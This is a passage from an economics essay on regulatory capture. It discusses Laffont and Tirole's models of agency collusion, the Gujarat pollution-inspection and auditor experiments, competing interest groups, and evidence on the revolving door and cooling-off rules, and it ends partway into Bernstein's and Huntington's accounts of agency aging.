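The ban can therefore be worthwhile where customers can investigate cheaply. It does worse than subsidies if the fixed cost is nearly certain, because the agency then has little to lie about while the ban still distorts the price. Sometimes both mandates do worse than an unregulated monopoly. If customers would buy the same quantity at any price up to some limit, a monopolist that charges the limit does not reduce consumption, and its managers have a full incentive to cut costs. Its profit is only a transfer from customers to owners, while regulation leads to favors, investigations and less effort to cut costs.

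Laffont and Tirole offer a reason why a ban on subsidies might exist, but they do not recommend one. Their reasoning depends on the fixed cost being uncertain. If the cost of each extra unit is uncertain instead, a lie about it changes the price under both mandates, so customers have a reason to check in either case.

### What random inspections missed in Gujarat

The value of an agency's discretion depends on how much its staff know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a rare measurement of that value, from an experiment with the pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat. The board's staff normally choose which plants to inspect. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random.

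The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that each group had 480 plants and that plants averaged about 1.2 inspections in the year before the study. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to, so they could not treat the groups differently on purpose.

Doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, in Microeconomic Insights, explains that plants just above the legal limit moved to just below it, while most others changed little. The extra visits found many more plants at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The board was most likely to punish plants in this second group, and its staff were already visiting them often. When the staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, but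 the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That estimate comes from a model in which the board directs its inspections to reduce pollution as much as it can. Discretion would be worth less if the board used it to protect friends. The count of extreme polluters does not depend on this assumption, though, and it is some evidence against favoritism. If the staff had been avoiding certain very dirty plants, random visits should have found those plants, unless the inspectors were also falsifying their readings. Gujarat's plants differed, like the towns with costs of $20 and $40, so treating them alike was wasteful.

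The experiment tested discretion over whom to inspect, not over whom to punish. Judging by figures in the supplement, even after a reading more than five times the limit, the board took no further action about 70 percent of the time. It may have had good reasons, such as a plant's promise to make repairs, or bad ones. The researchers would prefer milder and more certain penalties, such as a tax on emissions, together with devices that send readings straight to the regulator. At present the board judges a year's pollution from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each, so a fixed penalty would be only as accurate as those readings.

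### Random auditors instead of random inspections

In a parallel experiment, the same researchers studied private auditors, whom Gujarat's plants hired and paid to report on the plants' pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programs. Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

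Random assignment worked here because it stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, a freedom they could use to find a lenient one. The pollution control board's staff had used their own freedom differently, to find dirty plants. The bonus resembles the reward in Laffont and Tirole's model, which a government can afford to offer when it can independently check the truth. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The board adopted random assignment and double-checking for its environmental audits in January 2015.

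### Utilities where institutions are weak

Evidence from utilities covers more countries but is harder to interpret. Dal Bó and Rossi (2007), in *Corruption and Inefficiency*, studied 80 electricity distributors in 13 Latin American countries from 1994 to 2001. In more corrupt countries, the companies used more labor and other inputs to deliver the same service. Dal Bó and Rossi argue that corruption draws managers' effort away from running the company. In Laffont and Tirole's model, governments worried about collusion set easier cost targets, which could also explain the result. Or poor government could produce both corrupt officials and inefficient companies. The finding still suggests that the $50 million of waste in the reimbursement example is a serious concern, since companies in corrupt countries already tend to be inefficient.

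Weak institutions can make both price caps and reimbursement work badly. In *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (2009), Estache and Wren-Lewis distinguish between governments that lack skilled regulators, those that cannot keep long-term promises, those that nobody holds to account and those that struggle to raise taxes, and conclude that no single form of regulation suits them all. A government that cannot control its regulators has a reason to prefer reimbursement, because it leaves regulators with less to offer firms in exchange for favors. But reimbursement requires honest and capable auditors, and the same government may lack them. A price cap needs less auditing, but it gives more power to whoever sets the price, and a firm will cut costs only if it believes the government will let it keep the savings.

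Simple rules are most useful where cases are similar and outsiders can verify the facts that trigger the rules, as with a uniform tariff. Where cases differ widely and only the agency's staff know how they differ, as with Gujarat's polluters, a government does better to let the staff choose where to inspect and have someone else check what they report.

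## What happens when several interest groups compete?

So far, only the firm has tried to influence the agency. In practice, a regulator of power stations also hears from customers, unions, fuel suppliers and environmental groups. Laffont and Tirole found that adding a second group to their model can make regulation worse, although Gary Becker offered a reason to hope that competing pressures roughly cancel out.

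### Becker's limit on waste

*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) describes a contest between a group that wants a subsidy and the taxpayers who would fund it. Both sides spend money and effort on political pressure, and the balance between them determines the size of the subsidy. Taxes and subsidies cause waste, so taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar the other group receives. With a more wasteful policy, taxpayers lose more for the same gain to the other group, so they have more reason to oppose it. Becker therefore expects waste to limit subsidies, and efficient policies to win more often than inefficient ones.

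*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) illustrates this with a farm subsidy. Giving farmers $60 wastes $20 if they cannot easily expand production, but about $38 if they can, because the subsidy then draws more resources away from more valuable uses. Bullock suggests this may be why governments support the prices of crops, which need scarce land, more often than the prices of goods like pencils.

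Interest groups can spend more fighting over a subsidy than the subsidy wastes. In Bullock's main example, farmers gain about $35 from the subsidy and consumers, who also pay the taxes, lose about $42, so the subsidy wastes about $7. But the farmers spend $50 on politics and the consumers spend $41, which leaves both groups worse off than if neither had spent anything. Neither group can safely stop spending on its own, because if the farmers, for example, cut their spending far enough, the consumers' pressure would turn the subsidy into a tax.

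The evidence for Becker's theory is mixed. Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, found that countries with broad, fairly flat taxes had larger governments, and argued that taxpayers resist such taxes less because the taxes are less wasteful. But *Do Interest Groups Compete?* (2003), a study of pressure over additions to the US endangered species list, found that groups responded to their own costs and benefits but not to how hard their opponents pushed.

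Groups may also prefer a wasteful policy. According to *Inefficient Redistribution*, farmers may choose price subsidies over more efficient help because these keep people in farming, and farmers need to be numerous to keep their political power. Stigler's oil refiners, by contrast, worried about newcomers, who would have claimed a share of their subsidy.

### Adding environmentalists to the model

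Unlike Becker's groups, which push directly on policy, a group in Laffont and Tirole's model can influence policy only by paying the agency to hide what it knows. Laffont and Tirole add a group of environmentalists who live near the plant and suffer from its pollution. The damage, D(q), rises with the plant's output. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that these residents neither buy the plant's product nor pay the taxes that support it. The residents' transfer cost is λ_e, which includes the cost of organizing.

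The earlier electricity example fixed output at 10 million megawatt-hours. Suppose instead that the legislature raises the price when costs rise, so that output falls by 200,000 megawatt-hours for each $1 increase in the cost of a megawatt-hour. The agency still finds proof half the time, and the firm still spends $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit.

If the agency proves that costs are high, the legislature asks for an effort of 10 and the firm produces 10 million megawatt-hours. Without proof, the legislature asks a high-cost firm for an effort of only 8.5, to limit the rent of a low-cost firm. Each megawatt-hour then costs $1.50 more to produce, so output falls to 9.7 million. The environmentalists therefore gain if the agency hides proof that costs are *high*. If each megawatt-hour causes $4 of damage, the drop of 300,000 megawatt-hours is worth $1.2 million to them.

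The legislature now has to outbid two groups:

Firm: (1 + λ_f)(s1 − s*) ≥ Φ(e)

Environmentalists: (1 + λ_e)(s2 − s*) ≥ D(q_p) − D(q_n)

The agency is paid s1 for proving that the firm's costs are low and s2 for proving that they are high, and s* is its ordinary pay. A high-cost firm produces q_p when the agency has proved its costs and q_n when the agency has not.

The two groups want to hide different discoveries, so neither group's offer counteracts the other's. The legislature could pay the agency for both kinds of proof, but it saves money by also bringing the two levels of output closer together, which reduces what the environmentalists have at stake. If λ_e is also 1, the legislature chooses the policy in the last column below.

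| | Environmentalists cannot organize | Environmentalists can organize |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm's output with proof | 10.0m MWh | 9.9m MWh |
| High-cost firm's output without proof | 9.7m MWh | 9.8m MWh |
| Effort asked of a high-cost firm without proof | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Rent of a low-cost firm without proof | $26.0m | $26.4m |
| Agency's reward for proving low costs | $13.0m | $13.2m |
| Agency's reward for proving high costs | none | $0.2m |
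| Society's expected yearly loss | $2.72m | $2.74m |

The firm's rent rises because cutting the cost of a megawatt-hour saves more when the plant produces more electricity. The legislature therefore asks a high-cost firm for more effort when it has no proof of the firm's costs, and a low-cost firm gains more by posing as a high-cost one. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the firm earns more when the environmentalists are better organized. The firm and the environmentalists both benefit from an uninformed legislature, though for different reasons.

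The environmentalists gain nothing in this example because a high-cost firm pollutes slightly less when the agency has proof and slightly more when it doesn't, so its average pollution stays the same. Laffont and Tirole say that a group has power if its ability to organize changes the rules, whether or not the new rules help it.

Society's loss grows by only about $25,000 a year here, so this is not a strong warning about environmental groups. But the pressures do add up. The legislature now restricts output even when it has proof of high costs, whereas before it set the ideal output in that case.

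### Why consumers have no power in the model

Consumers also have a lot at stake, since they want high output and low prices. But even well-organized consumers would not change the outcome in this model. A low-cost firm produces the same amount whatever the agency reports, and a high-cost firm produces more when the agency reports its proof. Consumers therefore never gain when the agency withholds its proof, which is the only thing it can sell.

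The agency might threaten to hide its proof unless consumers pay. Consumers would have little reason to believe the threat, because the legislature already rewards the agency for reporting. But an agency that deals with many groups might build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

Environmentalists can have power in one case and none in another. Suppose the plant's output is fixed and the regulator is deciding how much pollution-control equipment the plant should install. If the legislature knows what the equipment costs, it can demand more equipment. The environmentalists now want the agency to report the cost truthfully, so they have no reason to pay it to stay silent. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole argue that poor people who receive welfare benefits want an efficient program because it can pay higher benefits. Rich taxpayers may have more power because an inefficient program limits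 the benefits they pay for.

This conclusion depends on the agency's information being hard. If the information is soft, a group may have to pay to get the truth told. In the two-town example, the expensive town might pay the firm to name it as the cheap one. The cheap town would lose as much from that lie as the expensive town would gain, and it can make a counteroffer. Laffont and Tirole find that the legislature may do best to allow the cheap town's payment, using one group to check the other, if the town can pay almost as efficiently as the government can raise taxes. If the two towns' costs are nearly equal, a single price is still better.

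### When the project can be stopped

So far we have assumed that the legislature must keep the plant running even if its costs are high. If the region can do without the plant, the legislature can instead refuse high-cost firms. As noted earlier, this ends a low-cost firm's rent. Output then no longer depends on what the agency reports, so the environmentalists have no reason to pay for its silence either.

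Suppose, though, that a high-cost plant provides benefits worth $5.46 million a year more than it costs society. Since costs are high half the time, refusing such plants loses an average of $2.73 million a year. Accepting them loses $2.72 million if the environmentalists are unorganized and $2.74 million if they can organize, so the legislature accepts high-cost plants only in the first case.

Organized environmentalists can therefore hurt the firm. In the earlier case they raised a low-cost firm's rent by $0.4 million, but here they cost it the entire $26 million. This example uses numbers chosen to be close, but in general, the more easily groups can influence the agency, the more attractive it becomes for the legislature to stop the project.

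With only two possible costs, the agency then has nothing left to do. With several possible costs, it could still help the legislature distinguish among the firms it accepts. Laffont and Tirole treat shutdown as an extreme case of removing an agency's discretion.

### Several groups, one official

Economists also study common agency, in which several groups each offer rewards directly to the same official. Each group states what it will pay for each possible decision, and the official chooses the decision that brings the most. *Reform for Sale*, by Lefebvre and Martimort, explains that if every group's offers fully reflect its preferences, the official chooses whatever is best for the groups and the official together. For example, a reform worth $10 million to one group passes even if it costs another $6 million. Lefebvre and Martimort consider this too optimistic, partly because it can't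 explain why some groups stay out of politics. In their version, groups pay only for outcomes they like and cannot see how hard the official works for them. A group with a small stake may then find that influence costs more than it is worth, leaving only the other groups to influence the official. *When Olson Meets Dahl* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2019) shows that free riding within a group weakens it further.

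### Who influences US rules

When a US federal agency writes a rule, it usually publishes a draft and invites public comment. Anyone can comment, including weak groups. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while other comments did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

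Later research found a similar pattern at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which reviews many rules before agencies issue them. Groups can lobby the office during its review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 of these rules. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

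Part of businesses' advantage may come from submitting more detailed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 rules on toxic substances in which regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments. An agency is not captured when it fixes a mistake that a company found in a rule, and these studies cannot easily separate the influence of good arguments from that of political pressure.

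Businesses also get more help from politicians. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions succeeded more often when they mobilized more members of Congress, and that legislators disproportionately sided with coalitions led by private interests. Weak groups may do better by finding varied allies. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies were especially responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organizations.

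### Electing the regulator

Most US states appoint the commissioners who regulate their utilities, but some elect them. Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, explains why the method of selection might matter even though the politicians who appoint commissioners face elections themselves. A voter has only one vote for governor and usually bases it on more prominent issues than electricity prices. A governor can therefore appoint a commissioner who suits the utilities without losing many votes. In an election for the commission, electricity prices are the main issue, so candidates have a reason to side with consumers.

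Besley and Stephen Coate compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1997 in 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators throughout. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 less a year, in 1992 prices, after allowing for differences in costs and other conditions. Utilities in these states were also less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers. Elections may have similar effects in other industries. Telephone rates were lower in states that elected their regulators, and life insurers doing business in California lost market value after the state decided to elect its insurance commissioner.

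Lower prices do not necessarily mean better regulation. A utility that cannot recover the cost of a new power line may not build it. States with elected regulators had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which Besley regards as suggestive evidence that utilities there invested less.

It is also unclear whether elections caused the lower prices. States that elect their regulators may differ in other ways, and too few states have switched methods to settle the question. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, adjusted for the political and economic reasons behind each state's choice of method. After this adjustment, electing the judges who review regulation still affected prices, but electing the regulators did not.

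### Strengthening the weaker side

Another remedy is to give weak groups a formal role in regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, propose including a public interest group in the dealings between an agency and a firm. The group would see the same information as the agency, take part in negotiations, and be able to take legal action if the agency did not.

An inspector who works with the same plant for years can learn when a warning is enough, but can also become too friendly with its managers. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion reduces the risk of capture, but also makes this kind of cooperation harder. An outside group that watches for favoritism could help prevent capture without ending the cooperation.

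Whether strengthening a group helps depends on how the group uses its strength. In Laffont and Tirole's main model, making environmentalists better organized always makes society worse off, even if a government subsidy pays for it, because they use their strength only to buy the agency's silence. They add, however, that stronger consumer groups may help if they bring in information and check the agency. This is a reason to support groups that gain from disclosure, and to give them access to evidence as well as money. Many US states do something similar by funding an office that argues for consumers in utility cases.

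An advocate can help prevent capture even if the firm can capture it too, because the firm may not be able to afford both the advocate and the agency. With a rent of $26 million and a transfer cost of 1, the firm can pass on favors worth at most $13 million. If the agency wants $8 million to hide its proof, the firm will pay. But if a consumer group has seen the same proof and wants $6 million to keep quiet, the total is $14 million, which is more than the firm can pay. A group that would settle for $1 million offers little protection.

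Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the advocate's place. They think even the possibility that an outsider will take part can have an effect, and give an example from Australia. In the early 1980s, a federation of consumer organizations had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes, so the standards body knew it might join later. The federation also trusted the body to warn it about important committees, because the federation would probably have found out anyway and caused trouble.

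There is little direct evidence that the full proposal works. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and call for others to try it. They mention that after Congress strengthened a law allowing private citizens to sue companies that defraud the government, citizens filed a rush of lawsuits, mostly against defense contractors. This suggests that outsiders will use legal powers if they have them, but the example involves fraud rather than negotiations with a regulator.

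Critics doubt that the approach would work widely. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that collaboration between interest groups is likely to last only when the issues are local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups can exclude those on the fringe.

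Someone must also choose which group speaks for the public. If the agency chooses, it can pick a friendly one. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a proposal to give every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. The most popular groups would receive public money and a place in negotiations. But people who have no reason to learn about a rule that costs them $2 a year may have no reason to learn what a group does with their voucher either.

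## Do future jobs in industry buy leniency?

A future job is the easiest to defend of all the favors a firm can offer an official. So many officials in the United States move between agencies and the industries they oversee that people call this movement the revolving door. Economists have two theories, with opposite predictions, about how the prospect of an industry job affects an official's work.

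The leniency theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The skill theory is that they work harder, because firms pay for expertise and officials can gain or demonstrate it by taking on tough cases. Michael Loucks's career, described in *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry 2026), fits the skill theory. As a federal prosecutor in Boston, he won a record $2.3 billion settlement from the drug company Pfizer. A year after leaving that job, he joined the law firm Skadden, Arps and began to represent drug companies.

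Whether the prospect of an industry job makes officials stricter or more lenient depends on what firms would hire them for. In a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che, officials can invest in technical expertise or in connections with other officials. As deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, officials enforce the rules more aggressively if firms want expertise, and less aggressively if firms want someone who can lobby the agency. Che also found that tolerating some collusion might make officials monitor firms more closely, because they have to find a problem before a firm will reward them for keeping quiet about it.

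Officials can serve the public badly under the skill theory too. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, point out that officials who expect to earn a living from knowing complicated rules have a reason to favor such rules.

### Why a firm may prefer hiring to bribery

Laffont and Tirole assumed that a firm and an official could hold each other to a secret deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, drop that assumption and ask why an official would trust the firm's promise.

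In the model, a firm repeatedly needs the government's approval for new products. A different official examines each product and then leaves the agency. If the product is dangerous, the official finds hard proof, which they can sometimes hide. If the official reports nothing, the government approves the product.

The firm would like to promise a well-paid job to any official who reports nothing. Once it has its approval, it could save money by breaking the promise and offering only the normal salary. But it has a reason to keep paying well, because later officials can see how it treated earlier ones and will report everything they find if it stops.

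Suppose an approval is worth $2 million to the firm, half of its products are dangerous, and officials can hide the proof half the time. The promise of jobs then wins the firm an extra approval for one product in four, a gain of $500,000 per product on average. In return, the firm must overpay every official who reports nothing, including those who really found nothing. That is three officials out of four. The largest premium it can credibly promise on top of the normal salary is

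δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

Here G is the value of an approval, q is the chance that a product is dangerous, η is the chance that the official cannot hide the proof, and δ is the value today of a dollar the firm will earn from its next product. If δ is 0.8, the largest credible premium is $500,000. The arrangement then earns the firm $125,000 per product after paying the premiums. Those future earnings are worth $500,000 today, the same amount the firm would save by breaking its promise once.

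If the firm seeks approval less often, it has less to lose by cheating. With δ at 0.5, the largest credible premium drops to about $286,000. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore expect jobs to buy leniency mainly where a firm and an agency deal with each other often.

A bribe doesn't work the same way, because a firm that hides it from the police also hides it from later officials, and so has no reason to pay afterward. Paying in advance doesn't help either, since an official who already has the money gains nothing by hiding the proof. But later officials can see who gets good jobs, so the firm and the official never need to discuss the matter, and a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal.

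Firms also pay bribes. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, when a secret deal can be enforced, the firm uses bribes if they are cheap to arrange and jobs if they are not. They suggest this is why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones, where the authorities watch officials more closely and firms last longer. A government that cracks down on only one may push firms toward the other.

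### Whom to bar

A government can stop firms from rewarding lenient officials with jobs by banning former officials from the industry, but this wastes their experience. De Chiara and Schwarz propose barring only the officials who reported nothing. The firm then can't use a job to reward silence, and officials have an extra reason to look for evidence, because finding and reporting it lets them work in the industry.

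Suppose a dangerous product does $3 million of damage and an official's experience is worth $60,000 to the industry. Hiding proof costs the official $100,000 in risk and discomfort, and each dollar of tax does 25 cents of harm. The table compares the options by how much more society loses per product than it would with honest officials who can take any job.

| Policy | Average loss per product |
|---|---|
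| Tolerate leniency | $275,000 |
| Ban all former officials from the industry | $60,000 |
| Pay officials $400,000 for each damaging report | $50,000 |
| Ban only officials who reported nothing | $30,000 |

The selective ban costs half as much as the full one because half the officials find proof and can take their experience into the industry. If that experience were worth more than $100,000, paying for damaging reports would be better still, though few governments would pay that much.

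The selective ban also penalizes honest officials who found nothing because there was nothing to find. It requires a clear line between decisions that help a firm and those that hurt it, which is hard to draw when, for example, officials set the size of a fine. A firm that is eager to hire officials might also neglect safety so that those officials have something to report.

US procurement rules already include such a ban. Officials who worked on a contract worth $10 million or more cannot accept pay from the contractor for a year. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a similar rule that would stop patent examiners from joining law firms to which they had granted patents. They add that the rule might apply only to patents that later prove unimportant.

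### Leniency at the patent office

The best evidence for the leniency theory comes from patent examiners. Most inventors apply to the US Patent and Trademark Office through a law firm, and many examiners later leave to work for these firms, which pay more. Within each technical specialty, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from firms they like.

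Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about 1.02 million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the later careers of the examiners who decided them. Examiners approved applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often, compared with an overall approval rate of 63 percent. The lower estimate adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success rate. An examiner who only wanted to display skill would have no reason to treat a future employer differently from other firms.

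Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks that make it less likely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later went to work there simply because they admired it. Examiners who left might well have looked for work at other firms with offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that hired them, and they were more generous to those firms too, by about 5 percentage points. They also favored firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favoritism toward future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

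The favored patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

Tabakovic and Wollmann think unspoken understandings are more likely than explicit deals, which is also how De Chiara and Schwarz expect the revolving door to work. They don't claim that favoritism is the patent office's worst problem. Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7 percent of the applications, and presumably few of those came from the firms that hired them.

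### Tougher securities lawyers, softer prosecutors

DeHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. If the lawyers who left had been currying favor, their cases should have ended more gently than their colleagues' cases, but more harshly if they had been building or displaying skill.

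On average, the lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages and otherwise got similar results. But those who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on every measure deHaan and colleagues used. Lawyers whose future employer ranked above three-quarters of the others in this specialty won 28 percent more in damages than lawyers whose future employer was average. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

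But lawyers who joined these specialist firms had weaker results on some measures if they were based in Washington or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Che's model offers a possible explanation, since such employers may value contacts more.

Miller and Curry found leniency linked to a similar career move in data on 1,053 federal prosecutors and 1,588 corporate defendants from 2001 to mid-2025. In cases handled by prosecutors who went straight into private practice, 37 percent of outcomes were lenient, compared with 30 percent for other prosecutors. Lenient outcomes included dismissals and agreements to suspend or forgo prosecution. Fines were also about $28,500 smaller, which is not much for a large company. The pattern was clearest when a large law firm represented the defendant, and those are the firms that pay best. A prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most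 about $190,000, while partners with a share in a top firm earn about $1.9 million.

Prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random, so prosecutors who left may have handled different cases from those who stayed. Miller and Curry don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Leniency and skill also may not be opposites here, because law firms want people who can negotiate a settlement, and a prosecutor can demonstrate that ability by negotiating one.

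The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they observe different stages of a case. DeHaan and colleagues could see only what happened after the SEC decided to sue. If a lawyer dropped an investigation as a favor to a future employer, the case would be missing from their data. Miller and Curry's measure includes decisions not to prosecute, and prosecutors who later left were especially likely to agree to these.

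The results from the patent office and the SEC may also be compatible, because an official could be tough in general but lenient with a prospective employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared different lawyers.

Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. According to a 1986 study that Lucca and colleagues cite, members of the Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted in its favor more often during their last year in office. But according to research that De Chiara and Schwarz describe, health officials in Brazil who later joined suppliers had bought goods at lower prices.

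### What hiring patterns can tell

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tracked staff moves across US bank regulation, using the career histories of about 34,000 current and former regulators from a professional networking site. If banks reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. If banks pay for knowledge of the rules, strict enforcement should lead more people to join the agencies to learn the rules, and more regulators to leave to sell what they have learned.

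Lucca and colleagues found that both movements increased when and where enforcement was stricter, as the skill theory predicts. But this is weak evidence against favoritism, because banks under pressure need people who understand the rules and would hire them even if they also preferred to hire lenient regulators. Lucca and colleagues accept that individual regulators may still have done favors that don't show up in the totals.

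Studies of firms that hire former regulators have a similar problem. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that when financial firms announced such a hire, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to their industry. Investors might have valued either the recruit's expertise or their ties to the agency. Emery and Faccio (2025) examined 12,869 firms and found that they were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left an agency within the past two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the recruits' knowledge, but the firms were also more likely to renegotiate their simpler contracts at the government's expense. Neither study shows how the recruits behaved while they were still officials.

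### What cooling-off rules do

Many governments make officials wait before working or lobbying for the industry they oversaw. In the United States, according to an earlier version of De Chiara and Schwarz's paper (2020), former officials may never try to influence a government decision on a specific matter they handled personally. The ban lasts two years for matters that were pending under their responsibility. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year. France is stricter and makes officials wait three years before joining a firm they supervised.

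Most of the American rules restrict former officials' contact with their old colleagues. A firm can still hire an official the day after they leave, and pay them well. The rules make the official's connections less valuable for a while, but they don't stop the firm from rewarding past leniency with a job. A ban on contact alone would therefore have no effect in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

Officials' use of a loophole in the one-year rule is unusually direct evidence that they care about future jobs. The rule applies only to employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examines the records of 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021. In 35 agencies, suspiciously many employees earned just less than the threshold. The paper estimates that 31 percent of regulators in these agencies gave up about $11,000 in pay to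 avoid the restriction, for example by turning down promotions. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its employees began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

This shows that officials protect their chances of an outside job, but not that they do so by being lenient. To test that, Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared the rules that agencies impose. The skill theory predicts that agencies with many such officials will impose more demanding rules, and the leniency theory predicts the reverse. These agencies had 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations, and the regulations they did have were cheaper to comply with. But these agencies also differed from others in their independence and in the industries they oversaw. Kalmenovitz and colleagues adjusted for many such differences but acknowledge that others could explain part of the result.

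Congressional staff have used the same loophole. PoliSciData summarizes a study of a law that restricted lobbying by staff who earned more than a set threshold. Staff moved into jobs that paid less than the threshold, and those who did were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists. A longer waiting period would give people even more reason to stay below the threshold. A rule that covered everyone in a given role, regardless of pay, would be harder to evade.

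Critics usually object that cooling-off rules discourage talented people from joining the government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate that abolishing the one-year rule would increase recruitment by only 0.1 percent and leniency by 1.3 percent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research, puts these increases at 0.07 percent and almost 3 percent. Both sets of estimates suggest that the rule reduces recruitment only slightly, but it is a mild rule, so they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a complete ban on industry jobs.

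Such a ban could do more damage, because some agencies already struggle to keep their staff. In Lucca and colleagues' data, about 88 percent of the bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Regulators with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others, and the typical stay was only six years.

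The clearest evidence that limits on later jobs make recruitment harder comes from politicians. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) compares US states that restricted their legislators' later careers at different times. After a state introduced restrictions, fewer new candidates ran, incumbents were less likely to leave, and more elections went uncontested. The number of independent and moderate candidates fell especially sharply. A Cato Institute research brief notes that the laws may also have reduced the influence of private interests, which the study did not measure. Regulators don't have to win elections, so the effect on them could be quite different.

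Restrictions also vary in how well they work. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier studies that found limited effects on utility commissioners and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency. A rule barring patent examiners from joining firms whose applications they had recently approved would address a bias that researchers have measured, but a ban on SEC lawyers joining specialist defense firms might drive away those who bring the toughest cases.

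## Do agencies become more captured as they age?

If firms and officials need a long relationship before they can trust each other's promises, capture should get worse as an agency ages. Political scientists suspected this long before economists modeled it. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) described an agency's life cycle in four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

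An agency begins with public anger at an industry. Reformers may need decades to turn that anger into a law, and the law is usually a vague compromise. The young agency is eager to enforce it but inexperienced, and the industry fights back in court. The reformers think they have won and move on to other causes. By maturity the agency has few allies and deals every day with the companies it regulates, so it tries to avoid conflict with them. In old age it works slowly, follows precedent and mostly protects the industry, until a scandal or crisis brings back the public's attention.

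### The railroads and their commission

Three years before Bernstein's book, Huntington (1952) told a similar story about the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the oldest American regulatory commission, in *The Marasmus of the ICC*. Marasmus is a medical term for wasting away.

Congress created the commission in 1887, after years of complaints about railroad rates from farmers and other shippers. The railroads and the courts kept it weak for two decades. Then farmers and shippers, with President Theodore Roosevelt's support, won a law that let the commission set maximum rates. By the end of the First World War, the commission had stopped the worst abuses, so shippers had less reason to stay active in politics, and farmers were losing influence as cities grew. The railroads had decided to accept regulation. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general, had predicted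 in the 1890s that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

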